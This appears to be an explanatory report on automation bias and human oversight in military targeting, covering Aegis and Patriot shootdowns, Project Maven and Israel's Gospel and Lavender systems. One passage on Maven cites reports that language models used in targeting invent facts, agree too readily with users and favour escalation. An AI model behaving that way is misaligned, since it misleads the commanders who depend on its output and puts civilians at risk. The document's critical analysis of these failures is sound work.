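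Aboard the Sides, 18 miles away, an operator read the transponder code and judged that the aircraft was an Iranian airliner. The frigate's captain decided it was no threat, partly because he thought F-14s were poorly suited to attacking ships. Unlike the Vincennes, his ship was not in a gunfight, and the aircraft was not heading for it.

The investigating and reviewing officers disagreed about whether correct reports would have saved the airliner. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the Aegis data alone. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it. He argued that an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles could still attack, and that even without the F-14 label it would have been assumed to be an enemy and treated the same way. If Crowe is right, the rules made it hard for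 any sensor reading to clear an aircraft that did not answer its radio. But Rogers was still weighing the evidence. He had told his superiors that he would fire at 20 miles, then let the aircraft pass that point because the ship had detected no fighter radar. Fogarty also called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft is not hostile. A correct report of a climb might have made Rogers wait longer, although by then he had less than a minute.

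The crew's mistaken account soon became the official one. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares the findings with Crowe's first public statement, which described an aircraft diving from between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, outside its normal corridor. When the findings leaked, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that the operators had been blamed, but the recommendations also covered equipment. Fogarty wanted an option to show altitude on the large screens, a transponder query that could follow the selected aircraft, and exercises with simulated airliners among the attackers. Crowe asked for more work on how the displays served people under pressure. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, the Pentagon announced changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators, and disciplined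 nobody. The Navy also began Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, a long research programme on how such teams reach decisions.

### Two friendly aircraft over Iraq

Aboard the Vincennes, the computer had the correct altitude, but people reported it wrongly. In Iraq, the Patriot software misclassified friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. The batteries were there to stop ballistic missiles and had no general air-defence task, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

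At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery mistook a Tornado returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait for an anti-radiation missile. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*, Patriot recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and other features, including the lack of a reply to its transponder queries. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered missiles from around the world, and the Tornado met them when it began its descent. The British board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

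A transponder reply should have protected the Tornado. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the inquiry suspected a power failure in the aircraft's identification equipment, which seemed to the crew to be working normally. The rules of engagement did not protect the aircraft either. The defence minister, Caplin (2004), told Parliament that the battery misidentified the Tornado while following its rules for self-defence.

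FlightGlobal also writes that the battery was in "autonomous mode", meaning that it was operating in isolation. Its communications equipment had not arrived from the United States, so it had no direct link to its battalion headquarters and only a poor view of the surrounding air traffic. The operators, not the computer, decided to fire. According to the Ministry of Defence, they had about one minute, and they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

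On 2 April another Patriot engagement killed an F/A-18 pilot, whom Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* identifies as Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the software had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. Automation seems to have played a larger part in this launch. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes a headquarters that saw an apparent incoming missile and ordered the launchers to be ready. Because the system was set to fire automatically, readying the launchers was enough to make it fire. The Defense Science Board's public summary does not give the time anyone had to intervene.

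In a third incident, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which bombed the radar in response.

The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls. The first was Mode IV, the encrypted transponder mode by which friendly forces recognise each other. It performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the board could not understand why nobody had fixed it. The second was isolation, which affected far more than the battery that shot down the Tornado. Patriot, Aegis and the Air Force's radar aircraft did not reliably exchange or match tracks, so a battery could be "very much alone". The third was that Patriot operated largely automatically and relied on operators who had learned to trust the software.

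That way of operating suited a heavy missile attack, but Iraq's was light. In 30 days Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board estimated that the roughly 60 Patriot batteries had millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat, so even a very rare error was likely to happen. Patriot shot down one friendly aircraft for every four or five missiles it engaged, though only about one for every 20,000 sorties.

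### Training people to trust the software

After the shootdowns, the Army turned to John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since its early years. The Army's air-defence leaders were worried about what they called "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation". In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley gives two main reasons for this trust. Developers had automated one function after another without working out what job would remain for the operators. The operators were left to watch a system that was nearly always right and catch its rare errors, which people do badly. The Army then trained crews as if this were easy. They rehearsed standard drills and had little practice in judging when a classification was doubtful.

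Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice a fully automatic one. This is true even if a person must approve each shot, when that person has no basis for refusing. The British findings fit his account. The Ministry of Defence judged the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado fully trained, but their training had covered generic threats rather than those specific to Iraq, and had not covered how to recognise a false alarm. A press account in the AI Incident Database calls the same crew inexperienced. Both descriptions can be true if the Army's standard for a trained crew left out the skill that this engagement required.

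The crews had reason to trust the software, because a ballistic missile leaves little time for doubt and a crew that questions every classification may let one through. The Defense Science Board counted eight of the nine missile engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage. But trust that suited ballistic missiles did not suit a sky full of friendly jets, so it lacked what Lee and See call specificity.

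The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, with changes to software, displays and training, and setting aside safe corridors for returning aircraft. It also urged the Pentagon to fix Mode IV, which a newer mode has since replaced. In 2005 DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, wrote that properly testing a Patriot battalion required simulators with realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft. Crews that face only simulated enemies have no reason to learn to hold fire. Hawley still considered training a weak point 14 years after the shootdowns.

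### How the Army and the Navy used their crews

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses Army and Navy air defence as one of three case studies of how people come to follow wrong machine advice. It looks at organisations as well as technology. Patriot and Aegis do similar work, but the two services gave their crews different roles. The Army let Patriot run largely by itself and expected its operators to step in when something went wrong, while the Navy kept more decisions with the crew and its captain.

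According to the Vincennes investigation, only the captain and his tactical action officer could release weapons, and several people each had to complete a step before the ship could fire. The missile system supervisor pressed one button more than 20 times without effect because the officer coordinating air warfare had not finished the authorisation. That officer was new to the post and had not completed his qualification for it. Rogers had moved his most trusted air-warfare officer to the seat beside him, and Crist thought this had removed a second check on reports from the consoles.

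The Navy's approach also had a weakness. It put more people between the sensor and the decision, so more of them had to take a colleague's word for what the sensor showed. Rogers trusted his adviser, who trusted the petty officer, whose report was wrong. Lee and See call this meta trust, and it failed even though the software's record was accurate. Kahn and colleagues recommend training, design and better processes to counter automation bias, but that bias explains the Patriot shootdowns better than the Vincennes. Rogers would have done better to rely more on the altitude the system recorded and less on the one his crew reported.

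The comparison suggests that adding a person to an automated system helps only if that person has the time, data and training to disagree with it. The comparison cannot show which service is safer, because it rests on a handful of disasters and the tasks differed. A Patriot battery in 2003 was waiting for ballistic missiles, while the Vincennes was in a sea battle near a busy civilian airport.

### Traceable, but not understood in time

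Investigators could learn a great deal about both shootdowns because people had written the systems' rules. The British inquiry could name the criteria that the Tornado's descent had met, explain why they were too broad and judge what the software would probably have done a little later. Fogarty's team could show that a query range had stayed on the airport while the aircraft moved away. After a similar error by a neural network, engineers could replay the same input and get the same label, but they would find no written criterion to correct.

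Even so, the record had gaps. The Defense Science Board warned that there was often too little data to determine the exact causes of the Patriot incidents. The Tornado inquiry took 12 months, and the Public Accounts Committee's *Twenty-First Report* attributes the delay partly to difficulty getting American technical data in a format that British systems could use. In the Vincennes case, nobody could recover what the captain had called up on his console, and Iran did not supply the airliner's flight recorder.

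The behaviour of both systems was simple enough to explain in a few sentences, but the crews needed that explanation before the aircraft appeared. A Patriot operator could not examine the classification criteria during an engagement, and the Vincennes's identification supervisor apparently did not realise that his query was still aimed at the airport. Fogarty recommended that the Navy review how it taught operators the query device's settings.

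## Project Maven: from sensor data to a commander's map

Project Maven is the best-known American programme for finding military targets with machine learning. It began in 2017 to help analysts search drone video, and by 2026 its software was helping US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in a day. Unlike Patriot and Aegis, it relies on learned models. Outsiders don't have the kind of record that Fogarty's team had, and for some strikes the US military says it cannot tell whether Maven was used at all.

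### From drone video to a programme of record

In 2017 Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, set up a team to bring machine learning into military operations and put Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel, in charge. The first job was labelling images. People had labelled 150,000 by hand by that December, with a million projected for January, according to Wikipedia's article *Project Maven*. A single detector might need 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson's 2026 book about Maven.

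Early results were poor. Shortform's *Katrina Manson on 'Project Maven'*, a summary of an interview with her, describes detectors that mistook trees for people, rocks for buildings and clouds for school buses. Some had been trained on civilian pictures of things like bridal veils and wedding-cake decorations. Operators stopped using them, which was a justified response to their errors rather than algorithm aversion. Google, an early technology partner, left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took its place.

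Cukor wanted detections to reach both intelligence staff and the people who fire weapons. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how Cukor found partners in the 18th Airborne Corps, an Army formation in North Carolina that deploys at short notice. The corps developed the Maven Smart System through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. These began in 2020 as a tabletop exercise in the basement of the corps' headquarters, according to the U.S. Department of War. At least 21 companies took part. They revised the software in 90-day cycles, and regular exercises soon showed whether a change had worked. Palantir became the main supplier of the interface and the workflow software, while several firms competed to supply detectors.

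The war in Ukraine, which the corps' commander called "our laboratory", gave Maven its first major test. American staff used it to find Russian equipment and passed the locations to Ukraine as "points of interest". The cloud computing cost $1 million a month.

When Probasco studied the corps' version of the system, it had no guaranteed long-term funding. In 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy defense secretary, decided to make Maven a programme of record, which gives a project a settled place in the Pentagon's plans and budget. CSET's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) links the decision to CJADC2, the Pentagon's plan to connect the sensors and weapons of all its services. By September, according to the Pentagon's AI chief, Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data (Croxton, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s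 everything app*, 2026). A single system saves staff from copying data between programs. It also means that when two headquarters agree about a target, they may both be relying on the same entry.

### From an image to an approved target

OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes an exercise on a summer evening in 2020. A program scanned satellite images and proposed a target, a decommissioned tank. Soldiers studying the same images in the command post agreed that it was a tank. The system then sent a message to a HIMARS rocket launcher.

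A soldier selects which detectors to run and on what data, and someone also sets the threshold for confidence scores. A low threshold lets through more real tanks, but also more rocks and lorries that resemble them. The system combines the detections with drone video, radar data and intercepted signals. By 2026 it was receiving more than 179 data feeds, according to Manson in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026).

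The results appear on a map that also shows friendly forces. Analysts review the images the software highlighted, an officer chooses among the possible targets, and the software can recommend a weapon. The strike request then goes up the chain of command for approval. After the strike, analysts examine the damage and store their assessment in the same system.

Probasco notes that the system can restrict data and change its display according to a user's role and clearance. This makes it possible to share a map with allies, and NATO members took part in a 2023 exercise. But secrecy might then prevent an allied officer who sees a symbol from opening the image behind it.

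### One hundred launchers among 100,000 vehicles

When targets are rare, most alerts can be false, as in the earlier example of military vehicles in civilian traffic. Another invented example shows how much a second sensor can help. A detector searches a region with 100,000 vehicles, of which 100 are missile launchers. It flags 95 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the 99,900 other vehicles. That produces 95 correct alerts and 999 false ones, so the share of alerts that are right is:

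95 ÷ (95 + 999) ≈ 8.7 per cent

The same detector has sorted 98,996 of the 100,000 vehicles correctly, and its maker could truthfully advertise 99 per cent accuracy.

A stricter threshold would make a larger share of the alerts correct, but it would also miss more launchers. If it lowered the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent but found only 80 of the launchers, about 44 per cent of the alerts would be right, and the number of launchers missed would rise from five to 20.

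A second sensor can remove most of the camera's false alarms. Suppose a radar of equal quality checks every vehicle that the camera flagged, and its mistakes are unrelated to the camera's. It would flag about 90 of the 95 launchers and about ten of the 999 other vehicles, so roughly 90 per cent of the vehicles that both sensors flag would be launchers.

That improvement depends on the radar making different mistakes from the camera. If the second source is a written report based on the same video, it repeats all 95 correct alerts and all 999 false ones, and the share of alerts that are correct stays at 8.7 per cent. Many real pairs of sensors probably fall between these two cases. A long lorry under a tarpaulin, for instance, might look like a launcher on both camera and radar. If the radar also flagged half the vehicles that the camera had wrongly flagged, about 500 false alerts would remain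 and only 15 per cent of the joint alerts would be right.

| Invented case | Launchers flagged | Other vehicles flagged | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 95 | 999 | 8.7% |
| One sensor, stricter threshold | 80 | 100 | 44% |
| Two independent sensors agree | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Two sensors share half the camera's false alarms | 90 | 500 | 15% |
| Second source repeats the first | 95 | 999 | 8.7% |

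A commander who reads "two sources" beside a symbol cannot tell whether the chance that a launcher is there is nearer 9 or 90 per cent. Knowing where the data came from would remove much of that doubt, and it matters more as the number of feeds grows.

An analyst can serve as the second sensor, but only if they judge the picture independently. Spending 30 seconds on each of the 1,094 alerts would take about nine hours. An analyst who is short of time and inclined to accept whatever the software marks will share many of its errors, but the log will still list each target as confirmed by a person.

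### Accuracy in snow, jungle and desert

Published accuracy figures for Maven are scarce, and several describe models that the programme has probably replaced. *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), in which the little-known site Bot Mutiny summarises an investigation by The Intercept and the monitoring group Airwars, repeats Manson's figures for the first generation of models. Those models correctly detected fewer than 30 per cent of objects in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times fewer than 10 per cent.

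*Point, click, destroy* describes a clearer case of distribution shift. The models' success rate fell from 70 per cent in Afghanistan to 30 per cent in the Philippines. People stood out against the dusty yellow ground in Afghanistan, but in the Philippines they walked in front of thick green jungle. The models had apparently learned to recognise people against a particular background. In Ukraine, the models had trouble with snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets.

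More recent reports give similar numbers. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) says accuracy can fall below 30 per cent in desert such as western Iraq, where weather can abruptly change how the ground looks. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) cites Defense Department data showing overall accuracy of roughly 60 per cent. Both articles date from March 2026, but the measurements may be older. No test results appear to be public for the models US forces used against Iran. As with Ukraine's figure of 70 per cent, it is also unclear whether the errors were missed objects or false alarms.

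In the launcher example, if the detection rate fell from 95 to 30 per cent, there would be 30 correct alerts and 999 false ones, so fewer than 3 per cent would be right. Even if two independent sensors, both degraded in this way, had to agree before raising an alert, only about half of their alerts would be right, and they would miss 91 of the 100 launchers. The commander's map would look emptier, and the commander could easily mistake this for a smaller threat.

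Soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps told Probasco's team that they had noticed such a decline in one detector's accuracy as the weather changed, and had worked with its developers to improve it. Operators sometimes switched detectors off when accuracy fell. Some had been dismissive at first, but Probasco thinks their scepticism later became justified because it followed what the detectors could do, which Lee and See would call good resolution.

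To do all this, the soldiers needed the original images, enough practice to notice a decline in the system's performance, and an engineer who would listen to them, but they did not need to understand neural networks. The engineers worked beside them in exercises and on deployments.

### Twenty people in place of 2,000

Much of Maven's reputation rests on a comparison of staff numbers. Probasco reports that the 18th Airborne Corps, using about 20 people, matched the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000. Many consider that cell the most efficient in US military history. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth later said the small team had outperformed the old one. At the time, he headed the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs part of Maven.

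The comparison is good evidence that Maven saves labour, but it provides little evidence about whether the targets were correct. It does not define "performance" or count wrong targets, missed targets or civilians harmed. The corps developed its methods largely in exercises against practice targets, whereas the 2003 cell was fighting a war. Some of the labour saving may come from ordinary software. Without Maven, staff collect data, match weapons to targets and request permission by hand, and a digital form would speed up these steps even if people still searched every image.

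In 2024 Army leaders hoped that firing units would be able to make 1,000 decisions an hour on whether to choose or dismiss a target. By 2026 Airwars, citing Whitworth, had reported that Maven could already do so. For a cell of 20 people, that rate leaves 72 seconds of one person's time per decision, if they do nothing else and only one person assesses each target. Dismissing a cloud is easy, but deciding whether a building is still used for the same purpose could take much longer.

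### What language models added

Manson says Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models (programs that read and write text) and about 5,000 afterwards. These figures must measure something other than Whitworth's 1,000 decisions an hour, and it is unclear what "process" covers. According to Military Times, Claude, a language model from the American company Anthropic, ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts legal justifications for strikes.

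In Endsley's terms, these tasks go beyond perception. An analyst can check a box drawn on an image by looking at the image. Checking a ranking means reading the reports behind it and working out what the model left out, which could use up much of the time the ranking saves. A draft legal justification may be harder still to judge, because a paragraph can read well even when a fact in it is wrong or years out of date. Manson says the US military knows that these models tend to invent facts, agree too readily with their users and favour escalation, but lacks sufficient fixes.

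In a dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic refused to remove safeguards against the use of Claude for surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and in March 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a "supply chain risk". Airwars, citing other reports, wrote that American forces were still using Claude widely in the bombing of Iran.

Manson also describes an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the system at first but came to support it. He found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared, with little idea why the software had flagged them. GZERO Media summarises her view as being that commanders still make the final decision but are gradually losing the ability to cross-check what it is based on.

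This is one soldier's experience, and it does not show how many of the targets he accepted were wrong. If nearly all were right, the habit may have done little harm. But he had no good way to find out. Hawley described Patriot crews in the same position, having to approve shots without a basis for refusing. The soldiers who switched off their detectors had also learned to work with the system through use, but they compared its output with something else, which the targeter, by Manson's account, mostly did not do.

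### A vehicle in Barisha and a strike in Iraq

In October 2019 US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the American surveillance was focused on the compound. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack on it. The account draws on Manson's book and on interviews by the American broadcaster NPR.

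A man called Barakat told NPR that he was in the vehicle with two friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, on the way home from work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends, blew off Barakat's right arm and partly disabled his left hand. The US military rejected his claim of harm. It opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the results.

The software correctly detected a vehicle on the road. If Barakat's account is true, the failure came afterwards, when somebody had to decide what a vehicle near a raid meant. The software had given the commander one more object to judge, at a moment when an approaching car might have carried fighters. Better detection can also prevent harm. Manson describes another case in which the software detected a farmer in a field that soldiers were about to strike, and they cancelled the attack.

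Maven's part in the Barisha strike became public only in 2026. The military has contradicted itself about whether the software was involved in the strikes of 2 February 2024, when the United States hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria overnight. Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped to identify threats. The military later accepted that it had unintentionally killed one civilian. Airwars identified him as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who died when a strike hit a parked car a few metres from him.

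When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had caused the error, a Central Command spokesperson said there was "no indication" that anyone had used it in the targeting. The spokesperson then said that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those Moore had described. The first answer implies that somebody had checked, which the second implies was impossible. Airwars has read hundreds of the military's civilian harm assessments and found none that examined the technology used to choose the target.

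If the second answer is accurate, the obstacle is a missing record, and explaining the neural network would not replace it. An investigator first needs to know that a detector contributed, which version it was and what image it processed. Whitworth said in 2025 that his agency had created a standard label for AI-generated intelligence products. Such a label would help if it stayed attached to a target until the strike.

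### Somalia before and after Maven

Maven arrived at Baledogle, a base in Somalia used by US special forces, in December 2017. Its models had first trained on thousands of hours of drone video from the country. Colin Carroll, who led the integration of Maven, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than America's better-known wars. In November 2026, Airwars and The Intercept compared the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after.

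| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths rose faster than strikes, from about 0.39 per strike before Maven to 0.52 after. Had the earlier rate continued, the 153 strikes after Maven would have killed about 60 civilians. By that arithmetic, the larger number of strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for about 19.

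Looser rules for strikes could alone explain why both strikes and deaths per strike increased, so neither increase shows that Maven had an effect. In 2017 President Trump's administration declared parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". It loosened the requirement that commanders be nearly certain that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed, and it let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. The Nation's *Death From Above* (2019) adds that US forces no longer needed a target to pose a threat and could attack anyone they considered a member of the armed group Al Shabab.

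The number of strikes is uncertain too. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that other countries' forces also attack targets in Somalia. A Somali official who credits "international partners" with a strike may not mean the United States. The Airwars data remain an important source, but other countries may have carried out some of the 64 and 153 strikes.

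Official figures are far lower. During the period that Airwars studied, US Africa Command repeatedly said it had assessed that no civilians were killed or injured. In 2019 Amnesty International found credible evidence of 14 civilian deaths in five strikes. A more recent Arabic-language Al Jazeera report, citing The Guardian, says that the command has accepted six civilian deaths in all its years of operations in Somalia, while Airwars counts up to 170. The November 2026 article contains no response from the Pentagon. Palantir responded that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war.

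The same data do not support Palantir's claim. Shabibi finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, but writes that establishing AI's role across enough cases is "nigh impossible", because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. A fair test would compare strikes with and without Maven under the same rules and in similar places. The military may hold the records for such a test, although its answers about al-Rawi's death raise doubts that it does.

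### Iran and the school at Minab

The US war with Iran began on 28 February 2026. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* states that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before the system existed. Military Times, citing The Washington Post, reports only that the software generated hundreds of strike coordinates in that time. Maven may therefore have proposed some targets and only helped staff to manage others. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, confirmed in March that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data.

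On the first day, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. UN and Iranian officials said at least 168 people died, including more than 100 children under 12. Other reports put the toll at 175 or more. The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show that the building was inside the base's perimeter until a dividing wall went up sometime between 2013 and 2016. By 2026 the school had been open for several years and had its own website.

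The most likely explanation so far comes from preliminary findings and unnamed sources. According to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026), The New York Times reported that Pentagon investigators had provisionally concluded that US forces were responsible and had made a targeting mistake. People briefed on the findings told CNN that Central Command had drawn up the coordinates from intelligence that the Defense Intelligence Agency had supplied but not updated to show the school.

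It has not been proven that Maven or Claude played any part in choosing this target. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school and, if so, whether a person had verified the target. Forty-six Democratic senators sent a similar request. Both groups were still waiting for an official explanation later that month. *US senator wants clarity on AI role in US-Israel war on Iran*, published by Iran's Mehr News Agency, quotes one US senator who saw "no reason to believe" that AI had been involved in targeting but wanted to know for a fact.

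Former military officials told the news site Semafor that humans, not AI, were to blame, because people had maintained old data and fed it into Maven. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company and has no inside knowledge of the strike, also thought the missile had simply followed the coordinates it was given. If they are right, a more accurate detector would have saved the school only if somebody had run it on a recent image and acted on the result.

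By that account, the detector was not at fault, but other parts of the system may have contributed to the error. A building can appear as a new symbol on a map even if the data about it is ten years old. A staff officer working through a few targets might look up each one and find the school's website. With 1,000 targets in a day, officers have less time for that, and a ranking or draft justification based on the old entry would repeat its mistake. As in the launcher example, this would be a second source that adds no information. There is no public evidence that this happened at Minab, but a record of the entry's date, its source and everyone who checked it would help establish whether it did.

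Congress took up the wider question of approval again on 16 September 2026, when the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the House of Representatives, held a hearing on the human rights and humanitarian effects of military AI (*Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, 2026). Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses doubted whether human approval is enough to keep people in control of decisions that AI supports. Two months later, governments at a United Nations conference were considering talks on a treaty about autonomous weapons. According to Bot Mutiny, the definition before them covers only systems that both select a target and strike it, so a treaty using that definition would not apply to Maven, where a person still gives the approval.

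## Gaza: the Gospel and Lavender systems

The Israeli military has used at least two AI systems to propose targets in the war that followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, in which fighters killed around 1,200 people in Israel and abducted about 240. The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other fixed sites. Lavender scores people on how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Its scores are harder to check than Maven's detections, because an analyst can tell from an image whether an object is a tank but not whether a man belongs to Hamas. Israel has not published either system's design, so most of what outsiders know comes from short official statements and from officers who spoke to journalists anonymously.

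### What each system reportedly did

The most detailed account of the Gospel is +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* (November 2023). The Israeli magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call, interviewed seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community. They said that the Gospel recommends targets, including private homes where suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad live. Each target file includes an estimate of how many civilians an attack would kill, and commanders set a limit on that number. Under a directive called "Collateral Damage 5", officers could strike any target with an estimate of five or fewer.

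The military has described the Gospel as a tool that quickly extracts intelligence and makes a recommendation to a researcher. According to a statement quoted by the Northeast Herald, the goal is for that recommendation to completely match the identification a person makes. As with Maven's analysts, a match is good evidence only if the person makes the identification independently.

The main source on Lavender is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), in which six intelligence officers described their work with AI targeting during the war. They said the software learned the characteristics of known Hamas and Islamic Jihad members, searched for those characteristics in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100. A second program, called "Where's Daddy?", tracked the people on the resulting list and alerted an officer when one of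 them came home. The officers said the military bombed suspected fighters in their houses, usually at night with their families there, because it could find them most easily at home.

Nobody has published the characteristics Lavender uses. Articles about it often list three: sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) cites them as features that Israel reportedly used. But +972 Magazine took them from a 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, who recommends a "target machine" that uses such features but doesn't name Lavender. The examples may show how Lavender's designers thought.

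### From a score to a list

Soldiers have always identified enemies by indirect signs. Combatants are lawful targets because they belong to the enemy's forces, and a uniform is only evidence that they do. Wolf calls such evidence a proxy feature. Fighters in Gaza mix with civilians and have no single sign as reliable as a uniform, so software has to combine many weak ones. In one of Wolf's invented examples, a person who shows all ten of a system's features has a 90 per cent chance of belonging to the enemy's forces, and the chance falls to 80 per cent for a person who shows nine.

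Someone then has to decide how high a score puts a person on the list. Wolf illustrates the choice with a threshold so strict that 99 per cent of the people above it are members of an armed group, but half of all members fall below it. The table applies those figures to an invented town of 100,000 people, 1,000 of whom are members.

| Lowest score listed | Members listed | Members missed | Civilians listed | Names that are right |
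|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 500 | 500 | 5 | 99% |
| 70 | 800 | 200 | 89 | 90% |
| 50 | 950 | 50 | 950 | 50% |

Lowering the threshold from 70 to 50 adds 150 members and 861 civilians to the list, so about 85 per cent of the added names are civilians. This matters most to an army that works down its list, because once it has struck the people with high scores, it has to choose from the added names, which are much less likely to be members than the names on the list as a whole.

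According to +972 Magazine, a senior Israeli officer it calls B. said that on days without enough targets, his unit attacked at a lower threshold because superiors kept shouting for more. He also said that when the military defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the software began to list police officers and civil defence workers.

The 10 per cent error rate comes from a check about two weeks into the war. Intelligence staff examined a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected and found that it had identified 90 per cent correctly. The sample was probably large enough, since even 300 people would give a margin of error of about three and a half percentage points either way. But the check covered only the threshold and conditions at that time. If B. is right about the lowered thresholds, the error rate among people added on those days was probably higher than 10 per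 cent.

It is also unclear what counted as correct. The staff reportedly checked whether people were affiliated with Hamas, which also governed Gaza and employed many civilians. A source who had worked with Lavender's data scientists said they used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. If the staff who checked the sample used the same definition, they would have counted a listed civil defence worker as correct.

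The war then changed the data. One source said that during the fighting Palestinians constantly changed phones, lost them or gave them to relatives. By late November 2023, 1.7 million people had left their homes. If Lavender did treat new phones and addresses as suspicious, this distribution shift would have raised the scores of ordinary refugees. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* finds no indication of a process for correcting the model while it was in use.

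### What a reviewer can check

Suppose a reviewer receives a name with a score of 85. The reviewer cannot tell from the number whether it came from a dozen phone calls to a battalion commander or from a second-hand phone. Nor can they see which facts behind the score are old, or catch any they know to be wrong.

Wolf describes two ways a reviewer can catch an error. The first is to look at some of the same data and judge whether the result seems plausible, although nobody is likely to reconstruct a calculation with so many features in the time available. The second is to apply a test that the software has not already used, which works only if the test is suited to the errors the software makes.

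The officers told +972 Magazine that they applied one such test to suspected junior members by checking that the target was a man, often by listening to a voice. The armed groups had no women in their ranks, so a woman's name was probably a mistake. If ten names in 100 were wrong and half of those belonged to women, the test would remove five and cut the error rate to about 5 per cent. But B. said that most mistakes occurred when a member gave his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man, and the test would catch none of these. Asking who had used the phone that week might have caught many of them without anyone having to explain the model.

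The reviewers' main obstacle was therefore probably opaque data rather than an opaque model. Human Rights Watch (2024) concludes that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

### The dispute over human review

The debate has centred on three numbers reported by +972 Magazine. Four sources said that Lavender had marked some 37,000 people as suspected militants. The military reportedly knew that about 10 per cent of Lavender's selections were errors, and a source identified as B. said he spent 20 seconds on each target. He said he had "zero added value as a human" and served only as a stamp of approval.

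The figure of 37,000 was a peak that changed with the threshold, and it counts people listed, not people attacked. The military said that it had struck 15,000 targets of every kind by 10 November 2023, so it could not have bombed most of the people on the list in the first five weeks. Applying the 10 per cent error rate to all 37,000 gives 3,700 people wrongly listed, or about one in 620 of Gaza's residents. As with Maven's false alarms, a low rate still produces many errors. The 20-second figure comes from one officer's account of his own work.

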